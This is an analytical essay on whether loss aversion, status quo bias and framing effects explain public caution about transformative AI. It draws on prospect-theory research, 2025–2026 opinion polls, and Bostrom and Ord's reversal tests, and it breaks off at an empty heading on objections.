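# Loss aversion and status quo bias in public attitudes to transformative AI

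## What loss aversion, status quo bias and framing are

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Status quo bias is a mistaken preference for an option because it is the existing one. A framing effect is a change in people's answers that comes from how someone describes a choice or an issue. Psychologists and economists developed these ideas by studying choices about gambles, coffee mugs and insurance policies. The ideas are also relevant to attitudes to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes work, medicine and daily life on the scale of the industrial revolution. In polls, more people want AI to slow down than to speed up, and one explanation is that people give too much weight to what they might lose and prefer things as they are.

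That explanation is hard to apply to AI because an AI system seldom brings only gains or only losses. A system that answers customers' calls may make phone contracts cheaper and put call-centre staff out of work. Someone who takes today's jobs for granted sees job losses, partly offset by a lower price, while someone who already counts on the cheaper contract sees any delay as the loss. They differ only in their reference point, the state against which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss.

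### The value function

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out in 1979 to describe how people actually choose under risk, puts this into arithmetic. In the theory people value changes from a reference point, and total wealth plays no part. In the simplest version:

- a gain of x counts as x;
- a loss of x counts as −λx.

The loss aversion coefficient, λ, is the weight people give a loss divided by the weight they give an equal gain. A value of 1 means no loss aversion. Below 1, gains weigh more than losses, which researchers call loss tolerance.

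Suppose a bet offers an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. On average it pays 75 − 50 = 25, so a person who cares only about the average accepts it. A person with λ = 2 counts the loss of 100 as 200, values the bet at 75 − 100 = −25, and refuses it. The break-even point is λ = 1.5, so one refusal shows at most that λ exceeds 1.5. To estimate λ, researchers offer a series of bets and look for the point where the person switches between accepting and refusing.

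The same calculation applies to outcomes that are certain. Suppose AI saves a household 150 a month in cheaper goods and costs it 100 a month in wages, leaving it 50 ahead. If the household judges the two changes separately with λ = 2, it counts 150 − 200 = −50 and would rather AI had not come. Suppose that once it is used to the new prices and wage, a government proposes to reverse both. The household would regain 100 and lose 150, which it counts as 100 − 300 = −200, so it opposes the proposal. λ and the amounts are the same in both cases, but the household's reference point has changed. A household that nets the two amounts before judging them would see AI's arrival as a gain of 50. Loss aversion therefore predicts caution about AI only when combined with assumptions about where people put the reference point and how they bundle the consequences.

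### Why people keep what they have

Loss aversion favours the present when the present is the reference point. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, explain that people treat the drawbacks of leaving the status quo as losses and the advantages as gains, and give more weight to the losses. For example, if one job pays better, another has a shorter commute, and everyone values each advantage at 10, a newcomer would be indifferent between the jobs. But if losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), a person who already holds either job values a move at 10 − 20 = −10 and stays.

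Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey by Hartman, Doane and Woo in which most California electricity customers preferred the service they already had. One group had much more reliable service than the other. The researchers asked each group to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, including its current service. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% ranked their current service first, and only 5.7% preferred the low-reliability service at a 30% discount. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% ranked their current service first, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service at a 30% higher price. The groups differed little in income and electricity use. Kahneman and colleagues concede that the low-reliability group might simply have learned to live with power cuts, so the survey alone does not show why people preferred their current service.

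In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) randomly assigned 486 students, most of them first-year MBAs, to different versions of hypothetical decisions. In one decision, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and can invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. A neutral version presented the four options equally. In the other versions, a large part of the inheritance was already invested in one of them, and the text said that the cost of switching was insignificant. In the neutral version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when the great-uncle had held bonds and 21% when he had held something else. The share choosing the high-risk company rose from 18% to 28% when it was the inherited holding.

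Some of these groups had fewer than twenty students, and the pattern did not hold everywhere. In a version with three options, the moderate-risk company was most popular when it was not the status quo. Pooling all their questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option half of people would choose when neither option is presented as the status quo is chosen by 59% when it is the status quo. With four options that would otherwise be equally popular, they estimated that 38.5% choose the status quo and 20.5% choose each of the others.

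Samuelson and Zeckhauser warn against reading these figures as a measure of loss aversion, because options also gained support from being the status quo in questions that mentioned no gains or losses. Of students picking a car colour from four, 22% chose red, compared with 53% when red was the existing choice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concluded that loss aversion is consistent with the results but cannot be the only cause.

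People also keep the status quo for reasons other than loss aversion. Switching can take money or time, and a firm isn't making a mistake if it keeps its old software because retraining would cancel out the savings. Thinking a decision through again also takes effort. People also expect to feel more regret over a bad result if they caused it by acting than if they left things alone. This motive is close to omission bias, which means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. An official with that bias might block a drug that would kill five patients and save fifty. The official might do this even while weighing a death and a rescue equally (λ = 1, or no loss aversion), out of reluctance to be the one who acts.

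The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask far more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues recount, one group of students at Simon Fraser University received mugs and named the lowest price at which they would sell. A second group, without mugs, chose at each price between a mug and the cash. Both groups could therefore leave with either a mug or money. The median seller wanted $7.12, while the median chooser switched to the cash at $3.12. A third group, of buyers, would pay $2.87, close to the choosers' figure. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the sellers' higher price to loss aversion, since only the sellers experience parting with a mug as a loss.

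The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a different reading of such results. People may grow fond of a mug once it is theirs, and acting on that fondness would be no more irrational than keeping a present from a friend. Bostrom and Ord therefore reserve the term "status quo bias" for cases where someone wrongly judges an option to be better because it is the existing one. A status quo preference is any preference for leaving things as they are, whether or not it is a mistake. Choice data alone cannot show whether such a preference rests on error or good reasons. The reversal test is a way to tell, by asking an opponent of a change whether the opposite change would be good.

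### How strong loss aversion is

For about three decades, the usual figure for λ was 2.25, the median in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) notes that this figure came from 25 graduate students whose answers had no financial consequences. The published version of the meta-analysis (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pools 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

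The mean of 1.955 is close to the rule of thumb that losses hurt twice as much, but the estimates behind it vary widely. The median of the raw estimates in the 2021 version is only 1.69, because a tail of very large values pulls the mean up, and unpublished papers reported values about 0.27 lower than published ones. In an earlier meta-analysis, Walasek and colleagues fitted one model to the original data from 17 articles and estimated an average of 1.31. These differences can change the predicted choice. A person would refuse the bet of 150 against 100 at 1.955, where it is worth about −23, but take it at 1.31, where it is worth 9.5.

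About half of the studies in the meta-analysis measured λ in university populations, so their estimates may not hold for the general public. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) reports incentivised surveys of 3,000 people representative of the US population, around half of whom were loss tolerant. In one sample of 1,000, 60% chose an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12 over a certain $0, although the bet loses money on average. Only 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh did the same. Economists asked to predict the results were almost right about the students but guessed 30% for the public. The public's choices did not simply reflect a fondness for gambling, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90 when no loss was possible.

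Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, also by studying people other than students in a laboratory. Their samples totalled 17,720 people, including European car buyers and more than 3,000 millionaires. They found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, but it was weaker in people who knew the subject well and stronger in older people.

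Part of the conflict probably comes from the range of bets offered. The car buyers could win €6 on a coin flip or lose between €2 and €7. Only the bet with a €7 loss would lose money on average, so people who tolerate losses had little chance to show that they do. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Zeif and Yechiam reproduced the result with the original method. When they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order to 2,001 people, loss aversion for small amounts disappeared.

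Gal and Rucker (2017) go further and question whether loss aversion exists as a general principle at all. Their review, *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, concluded that the evidence does not show that losses have more impact than gains on balance. They attribute much of what is called loss aversion to inertia, meaning that people do nothing unless they have a reason to act. To test this, they removed the option of doing nothing. Participants with a mug had to say how much they would pay to keep it, and participants without one had to say how much they would pay to buy it. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), the two groups named similar amounts. In another experiment, people who had received a pen or a chocolate bar had to choose between keeping it and taking the other, and the usual attachment to the first gift disappeared.

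The economist and blogger Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, finds the pen-and-chocolate result more convincing than the willingness-to-pay studies, which included hypothetical questions about repaired phones and lost notebooks. He notes that defenders of loss aversion can reply that forcing a choice shifts the reference point, but admits that this kind of defence is one of prospect theory's least satisfying features. Mrkva and colleagues have a better reply. If attachment to the status quo fully explained the results, long experience with a product should strengthen it, but their more experienced participants were less loss averse.

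Other replies concede more. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, call Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but their broader message worthwhile. Another 2018 reply in the same journal, also with the main title *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argues that the status quo is not always a neutral reference point and that people may use several reference points at once. A worker could then see AI as a threat to their current wage and, at the same time, see forgoing AI as losing a promised cure.

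Kahneman told Undark that loss aversion is "not a law of human nature" that must appear in every context, and that the concept is valuable because it is useful. Eric Johnson, one of Mrkva's co-authors, defended it on similar grounds, saying that without it researchers are left with a "zoo of partial explanations". The meta-analysis did not persuade Gal, since averaging many effects does not show that they share a cause.

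On balance, the evidence supports some loss aversion in many choices about money, with an average λ between 1.3 and 2 and large differences between people. It does not support applying a constant of 2 to every subject. More than four-fifths of the studies that Brown and colleagues collected paid in real or imagined money, and betting ten dollars on a coin flip is very different from losing an occupation.

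### Two kinds of framing

The best-known framing experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the participants must choose between two programmes. Bostrom and Ord give the results:

| What participants read | The certain programme | The gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live: 72% chose it | One-third chance that all 600 live, two-thirds that none do: 28% |
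| Deaths | 400 people die: 22% chose it | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds that all 600 do: 78% |

The two rows describe the same pair of programmes, because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. But support for the certain programme fell from 72% to 22% when the description gave the number of deaths instead of the number saved.

Many accounts, including Bostrom and Ord's, present this as loss aversion. Collins objects that it cannot be, and the arithmetic supports him. In the second row, every outcome is a loss or zero. The certain programme counts as −400λ and the gamble as −⅔ × 600λ, which is also −400λ. Because λ multiplies both values equally, its size cannot affect which option is preferred.

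Diminishing sensitivity, another part of prospect theory, explains the switch. Each further death or rescue adds a little less than the one before, which Tversky and Kahneman modelled by raising amounts to the power 0.88. Leaving aside how people distort probabilities, 200 certain rescues then have a value of about 106 and the gamble 93, so people choose the certain rescues. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the certain programme has a value of about −195λ and the gamble −186λ, so people gamble. The disease problem can't be used to measure λ, because that requires choices that mix gains with losses.

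Researchers call this equivalence framing because the two descriptions give the same facts. Participants in both groups have the same information, so a difference in their answers is hard to justify.

In emphasis framing, people read different facts. One group might read that AI could replace call-centre staff, and another that it could shorten the wait for a scan. If the first group is then more cautious, its members may have learned something new or been reminded of something they already knew, and neither is an error. Most framing studies about AI use emphasis framing, so a large effect in them shows that opinion responds to content, which is a weaker finding than the one in the disease problem.

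Such studies are usually survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups see different texts or questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers must come from what they read, apart from sampling error. A conjoint experiment tests many features at once. Participants judge a series of scenarios, often in pairs, and a computer randomly sets the features of each scenario, such as how far prices fall, how many jobs are lost and whether a person can overrule the system. The researcher can then work out how much each feature raises or lowers approval, averaged over all the others.

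That yields a weight for each feature, but the ratio of two weights is not necessarily λ. If losing 10,000 jobs lowers approval of a system by 12 percentage points and a 10% fall in prices raises it by 6, the ratio is 2, but nobody has shown that the two changes are equal in size. People may care more about jobs than prices without being loss averse. A better design would compare equal losses and gains of the same thing, such as 10,000 jobs lost and 10,000 gained. Even then, a participant could reasonably think that losing a job hurts one person more than gaining a job helps another, and that judgement would appear in the results as loss aversion.

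## What people say about the pace and effects of AI

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slow (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% said "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability-based panel between September 24 and 28, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

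Other pollsters found much the same. In May 2026, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

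Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on September 18, 2026. Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, yet the public is optimistic about scientific advances. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But most also wanted the government to give high priority to economic growth, and about half said the same of technological innovation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when registered voters had to choose, eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid advances meant to keep the US ahead of countries like China.

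### Jobs, medicine and private life

Americans are less one-sided about AI's effects than about its pace. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults how AI would affect the United States over the next ten years. 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one, and about a third an equal mix (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The centre also asked about particular areas, some in that survey and others in a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. The gap between the best and worst areas is very large.

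| Expected impact over ten years | Positive | Equal | Negative | Not sure | Asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 18% | 16% | 10% | Feb–March |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 28% | 31% | 17% | Feb–March |
| Education and skills | 29% | 25% | 40% | 7% | June–July |
| The economy | 19% | 26% | 38% | 17% | Feb–March |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 21% | 48% | 14% | Feb–March |
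| Employment and jobs | 12% | 23% | 58% | 7% | June–July |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 17% | 69% | 8% | June–July |

Small differences between rows from different months mean little, but medicine and jobs are more than 40 points apart on either measure. The same two subjects ranked highest among hopes and fears when Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. The most common hope was curing diseases such as cancer, which 48% ranked among their top three. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of Americans.

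*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of 251 studies by Biały, Elliot and Meckin, offers a better explanation for this pattern than a general dislike of anything new, which would not produce it. The review finds that people tend to support AI where they think it adds to what humans can do, as when it helps a doctor make a diagnosis, and are more sceptical where they see it replacing human judgement or threatening rights, as in surveillance. Some people are also wary of AI whatever its use. In a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News found that those who did not want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use in military analysis.

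Survey results also depend on the answers people can choose from. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March whether AI would do more good than harm in education or more harm than good, 64% chose harm. Annenberg's figure was 40%, but its respondents could also say that the effects would be equal, and a quarter of them did. Quinnipiac also asked about people's own day-to-day lives, and 55% expected more harm than good, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

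A survey from the University of Wisconsin-Madison gives a milder picture of personal life. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 2,519 adults online in October 2025. They asked how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society, for the average American and "for you personally", each on a five-point scale. These are the shares who chose one of the top two points:

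| AI will be… | Risky | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| for society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| for the average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| for you personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

People were about as likely to expect large benefits for themselves as large risks, and their pessimism was mostly about society. The experiments behind the loss aversion explanation, however, mostly concern people's own money and possessions. Someone who expects to do fine but worries about other people is not protecting their own endowment. They might be altruistic, or they might have absorbed bad news about AI that doesn't match their own experience. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 41% of employed people surveyed in February–March were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, a smaller share than the 58% who later expected AI to be bad for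 jobs in general.

In the Wisconsin survey, about 86% of people called AI at least somewhat risky for society and 75% called it at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60% must have said both. More people agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person (45%) than agreed that it would make life worse (35%). Yet 70% expected harmful unintended consequences, and 52% expected valuable ones. About a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. Estimates of gains and losses are unlikely to settle the matter for them, and a coefficient such as λ explains little about their attitudes.

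### The public and the experts

People who work on AI are much more hopeful about it than the public. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of AI experts but only 23% of the US public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. For the economy the figures were 69% and 21%, and for medical care 84% and 44%. The public's 44% for medical care is well below the 57% Annenberg found for medical research. The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap is consistent with people preferring AI as a research tool to AI as a replacement for their doctor.

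The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI, even though it expects AI to change less. Stanford HAI reports that experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public's estimate was 10%. Yet 64% of the public expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of experts.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, compared the expectations of US adults with those of Anthropic's staff. The survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, according to a Korean summary on the forum PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with only 5% of US workers.

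Among both the public and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. So the groups seem to agree on how automation affects employment but disagree about how much automation is coming. If so, convincing the public that AI will soon be far more capable could make people more worried about jobs. It could also make them more hopeful, since the staff expected much larger gains. When the researchers put the answers into an economic model, the median adult's answers implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Anthropic's employees are not neutral judges, since they chose to work there and many stand to gain if the company does well.

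Academic researchers have less of a stake, and they too differ from the public mainly over benefits. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from June and July 2024 and compares their answers with official surveys of the British public from 2023. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Over a third of the public, but less than 1% of researchers, did not think AI could have any positive impact on people's lives. When asked to pick out harms, though, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top.

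The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and the public had answered a year earlier. But an earlier survey by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues recount, found a similar pattern. About 41% of the 2,352 AI scientists in it saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Expertise goes with a stronger belief that AI will be useful, but it doesn't seem to make people think that AI is safe. The stronger belief in AI's usefulness can account for much of the gap between experts and the public, even if both groups weigh losses equally.

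### Outside the United States

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28% covered the United States, 8% covered China and 6% covered India. Optimism about AI tends to be higher in fast-growing economies. In international polls by the research company Ipsos, people in China and Indonesia have been far more likely than Americans to say that AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks.

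This has several possible explanations. Where incomes have risen quickly for decades, people may take further improvement for granted, so that their reference point already includes it and a delay feels like a loss. They may also have more to gain from a cheap tutor or a first medical opinion. Online samples in poorer countries tend to contain a larger share of city-dwellers and graduates than the population does, which could exaggerate the contrast. A comparison of national averages can't separate these explanations.

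National averages also hide mixed feelings within individuals. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries. Hope and alarm tended to coexist in the same person. One Israeli lawyer used AI to review contracts and feared losing the ability to read them unaided. The respondents had already chosen to use AI, so their answers can't show how optimistic any country is.

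### Why pessimism is not loss aversion

A belief that AI will do more harm than good can lead to the same poll answer as loss aversion, which concerns how much weight a person gives to those harms and benefits.

Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 60% chance of leaving her 100 worse off and a 40% chance of leaving her 100 better off. She expects to lose 20 on average, so she has reason to want AI to slow down even though she weighs gains and losses equally (λ = 1). Her brother thinks the odds are reversed, so he expects to gain 20 on average. But he gives losses twice the weight of gains (λ = 2), so he values his prospects at 60 − 80 = −20 and wants AI to slow down too. Both tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, though only the brother is loss averse.

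Asking what effect people expect helps a little, because the brother might then answer "positive". But someone who expects equal gains and losses and gives the losses double weight could easily call the overall impact "negative", so the reported belief would already include the weighting.

A better place to look for loss aversion is among people who want more caution even though they do not expect AI to be bad overall. There seem to be many of them. Surveys by AP-NORC and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast and 39% expect its impact to be negative. If the two samples are comparable, at least 25% of adults hold the first view without the second. Within a single Annenberg survey, 57% of people who expected equal amounts of good and harm said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive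 impact.

Loss aversion could explain these answers, but so could the belief that rules would prevent some of the harm without reducing the benefits much. Someone who believes this should want regulation however good they expect AI to be. To tell the two explanations apart, a pollster would have to ask the same people how likely and how large they think the gains and losses are, and then whether they would accept that mixture, which none of these polls did.

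Age differences give a reason to doubt that loss aversion is the main cause of pessimism about AI. Mrkva and colleagues found that loss aversion is stronger in older people, yet older people are the least pessimistic about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of June and July, 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. For jobs, the figures were 69% and 50%. Annenberg interviewed only 213 people under 30, but Eom and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample: 57% of those aged 18 to 25 chose one of the top two levels of risk to society, against 44% of those aged 65 and over. This does not rule out loss aversion, because young people have most of their working lives ahead of them and may expect to lose more than retired people, who have no job to lose.

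## The view that public caution is a bias toward the present

Polls alone cannot show whether people are cautious because they are loss-averse or because they expect harm, so anyone who attributes the public's caution to bias needs another kind of argument. One is Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, which they designed to expose status quo bias in debates about human enhancement. Another comes from an economic model of how loss-averse people vote. Together, the two arguments suggest that a public could keep rejecting changes that it would be glad of once they were made.

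### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord ask readers to imagine a genetic method of raising human intelligence that is medically safe and affordable. Many people think the results would be bad overall. Smarter people might get bored more easily, compete harder or invent worse weapons, and the rich might be the only ones to benefit. Bostrom and Ord put a question to anyone who thinks so, and the argument runs like this:

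1. The opponent judges that raising intelligence would make the world worse.
2. Someone asks whether safely lowering intelligence would make it better.
3. If the opponent says no again, they have in effect claimed that today's level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction makes things worse.
4. The opponent now has to explain why today's level cannot be improved on.
5. If they have no good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

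The fourth step depends on the claim that only a few of the many possible levels of intelligence can be local optima. It would be a coincidence if humanity's present level were one of them, unless something had pushed it there.

Usually the person who proposes a change has to justify it. The reversal test shifts that burden only to people who reject change in both directions. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should stay open to what they did not choose. He also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. Since he would welcome a reduction in that influence, Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass the test. The US President's Council on Bioethics fared worse because it expressed qualms about much longer lives, wondered whether lifespans were already too long, and then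 said it would not wish for shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord reply that, if the Council thinks both changes would be worse, it needs to give an argument for the present maximum.

An opponent can meet the burden. Evolution probably brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to its best value, which is a good reason to leave it alone. The cost of switching can also be a reason. The metric system may be better than American units, but the changeover could cost the United States more than it would gain. Risk is a third reason if the potential losses outweigh the potential gains.

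Bostrom and Ord think these defences fail for intelligence. Scarce food limited how large a brain could evolve, but food is no longer scarce. Society would go through the difficulties of switching once and keep the benefits permanently. The unexpected effects could be gains as well as losses, and smarter people might be better at preventing pandemics. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music. Bostrom and Ord suspect that dangers are easier to picture than benefits, and that this combines with loss aversion to produce an especially strong status quo bias.

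This last point carries over to AI fairly well. A call-centre worker can picture redundancy in detail but cannot picture a scientific field that does not exist yet. But people can imagine some of the benefits, since curing diseases was the most common hope in Anthropic's survey of Americans.

### The double reversal test

The downsides of switching are hard to add up completely, and a biased person might overestimate them. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised a second, two-stage test.

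In the first stage, a poison that will cause mild brain damage enters the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and it seems obvious that people should use it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will recover from the damage but keep the effect of the therapy, so they will be more intelligent than before the poison came. The question in the second stage is whether to add more poison to prevent this.

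Poisoning the water to stop people from becoming more intelligent would be absurd. But leaving it alone makes people exactly as intelligent as they would have been if a healthy population had taken the therapy. Anyone who accepts the therapy and refuses the poison therefore has a strong reason to presume that enhancing healthy people would also be good, unless they can name a difference in consequences between the two routes. Bostrom and Ord consider one such difference, that people in the story have had years to get used to the therapy, but doubt that it could matter enough.

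This burden is harder to meet than the one in the simple reversal test. An opponent can no longer just cite risk or the need to rewrite school curricula, because a person who refuses to add poison has already accepted both.

The story uses two meanings of "status quo": the current value of a quantity, which people preserve by taking the therapy, and whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which they preserve by leaving the water alone.

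Bostrom and Ord also give a case in which the status quo is preferable. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. If something threatened to make people shorter, growth hormone might be worth taking, but people could sensibly stop taking it once the threat had passed. Because they would stop, the case doesn't support making people taller.

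The same reasoning distinguishes some uses of AI from others. Suppose retirements threaten to double a hospital's two-week wait for scan results, and the hospital prevents this by having AI read the simpler scans. Five years later, it has recruited enough radiologists to cut the wait to one week if it keeps using the AI. Few patients would want the hospital to switch the AI off and return to a two-week wait. Someone who agrees with them, but would have opposed introducing the AI if nobody had retired, needs to explain why the two cases differ.

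Suppose a call centre brings in AI during a labour shortage and applicants later return. Some people would want the company to remove the AI so the applicants could have the jobs. Their view is consistent, and the double reversal test gives no reason to call it biased.

### How loss-averse people vote

Alesina and Passarelli (2019), in *Loss Aversion in Politics*, built a mathematical model of elections in which voters judge a policy's benefits and costs separately and take the existing policy as their reference point. (They use λ for only the extra weight on losses, so λ = 2 in the sense used here is 1 in theirs.)

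Suppose a change would give each voter 120 in lower prices and take away 100 in job security, for a net gain of 20. If losses weigh twice as much as gains (λ = 2), the change feels like 120 − 200 = −80, and everyone votes no. If it came in anyway and voters got used to it, repeal would feel like 100 − 240 = −140, and everyone would vote to keep it.

Real voters differ, so suppose that the cost is still 100 for everyone but the benefit is spread evenly between 0 and 300. Without loss aversion, the two-thirds of voters whose benefit exceeds 100 would pass the change. With λ = 2, only the third whose benefit exceeds 200 support it, and it loses by two to one. Once it is in place, only the one-sixth of voters whose benefit is below 50 would support repeal, so the change survives by five to one, although its material effects on each voter are the same as before.

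Alesina and Passarelli call this growth in support the political endowment effect. They also show that loss aversion makes voters who want change want less of it, and that the old policy continues to influence the outcome even when a majority abandons it. In a version of the model where two parties have their own policy goals, the winner's policy becomes the new reference point and pulls the next election's expected result towards it. Alesina and Passarelli suggest that this may partly explain why Bill Clinton pursued pro-market policies after Reagan, and Tony Blair after Thatcher. If the model is right, a rapid introduction of AI would itself win supporters, as would a ban once people had got used to it.

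Alesina and Passarelli's main illustration is the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. Many polls at the time found more opponents than supporters. In January 2017, when President Trump had promised to repeal it, a majority favoured it for the first time, and by October 2018 polls had 50.0% in favour and 40.4% against. They also cite research that found similar reversals after New York City's smoking ban and British Columbia's carbon tax. Loss aversion could produce these shifts, but so could learning. Someone who opposed a law and changed their mind after seeing how it worked was not mistaken before or after the change.

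The voter who feels −80 and votes no is also not obviously making a mistake, since the loss may really feel that bad. The better case for a mistake is that the feeling fades. In the model, a change stings only until people get used to it, while the material gain of 20 continues. If getting used to it takes one period, then over n periods the voter gains 20n and loses 100 once to the sting, so anyone with more than five periods left should vote yes. In a 2015 working-paper version, Alesina and Passarelli add that majorities may partly fail to foresee how fast they will adapt. A voter with ten periods left who expects the loss to sting forever would turn down a net gain of 200 − 100 = 100, which is a mistake by their own standards.

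Young people should therefore be more open to change than old people, because they have longer to enjoy the results. The AI surveys show the opposite age pattern, but the model assumes that young and old people have the same material stakes, and with AI they do not.

### The pace of AI and the state of the world

The simplest way to apply the reversal test to AI is to apply it to the pace of development. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, only 27% of Americans called the present pace "about right", so most people do not treat it as the best one. The 64% who said "too fast" pass the test because they reject a faster pace but would welcome a slower one. Only the 27% need to explain why the present pace is better than either alternative, and some of them may have meant only that it was close to right.

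A defender of the bias view could reply that these people want the world to stay as it is, and favor slowing AI down only because it is the closest available option. If so, they would call almost any pace too fast.

This reply relies on a distinction between keeping the present state of the world and keeping the present course. The state includes today's jobs, today's doctors and the present abilities of AI. The course is rapid change. In most experiments on status quo bias, the same choice preserves both. For example, a student who leaves the great-uncle's money where it is keeps the same investments and also avoids having to act. But a pause in AI, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing or releasing more capable AI, protects the present state while changing the course, and it would require legislators to pass a law or companies to drop their plans.

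The charge that public caution is a bias toward the present can apply only to attachment to the present state of the world. People attached to the present course of AI development, such as an executive who thinks a new model every few months is normal, would oppose a pause. So would people with omission bias, if they saw a pause as an action and further development as letting things happen.

To test for attachment to the status quo, a pollster could ask opponents of more capable AI whether they would prefer AI to be less capable than it is now. Some would say yes, and people who think creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits could say so without contradicting themselves. Others would reject both more and less capable AI, and they would have to explain why the AI of late 2026 happens to be best. The suspicion of bias is strongest for this second group. AI has improved so much that someone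 who gave those answers in both 2023 and 2026 would have endorsed two very different levels of technology, each when it was current. But polls about AI's pace and overall impact cannot show how many people think this way.

Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that even these people have a defence. The reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. Transformative AI is a very large change by definition. A person could want somewhat better diagnostic tools and still think that AI able to do nearly all human work would be worse than what we have. The test is a stronger challenge to someone who opposes the better diagnostic tools. It offers little guidance on when to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom built a separate model for that question in 2026.

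### Objections to the tests

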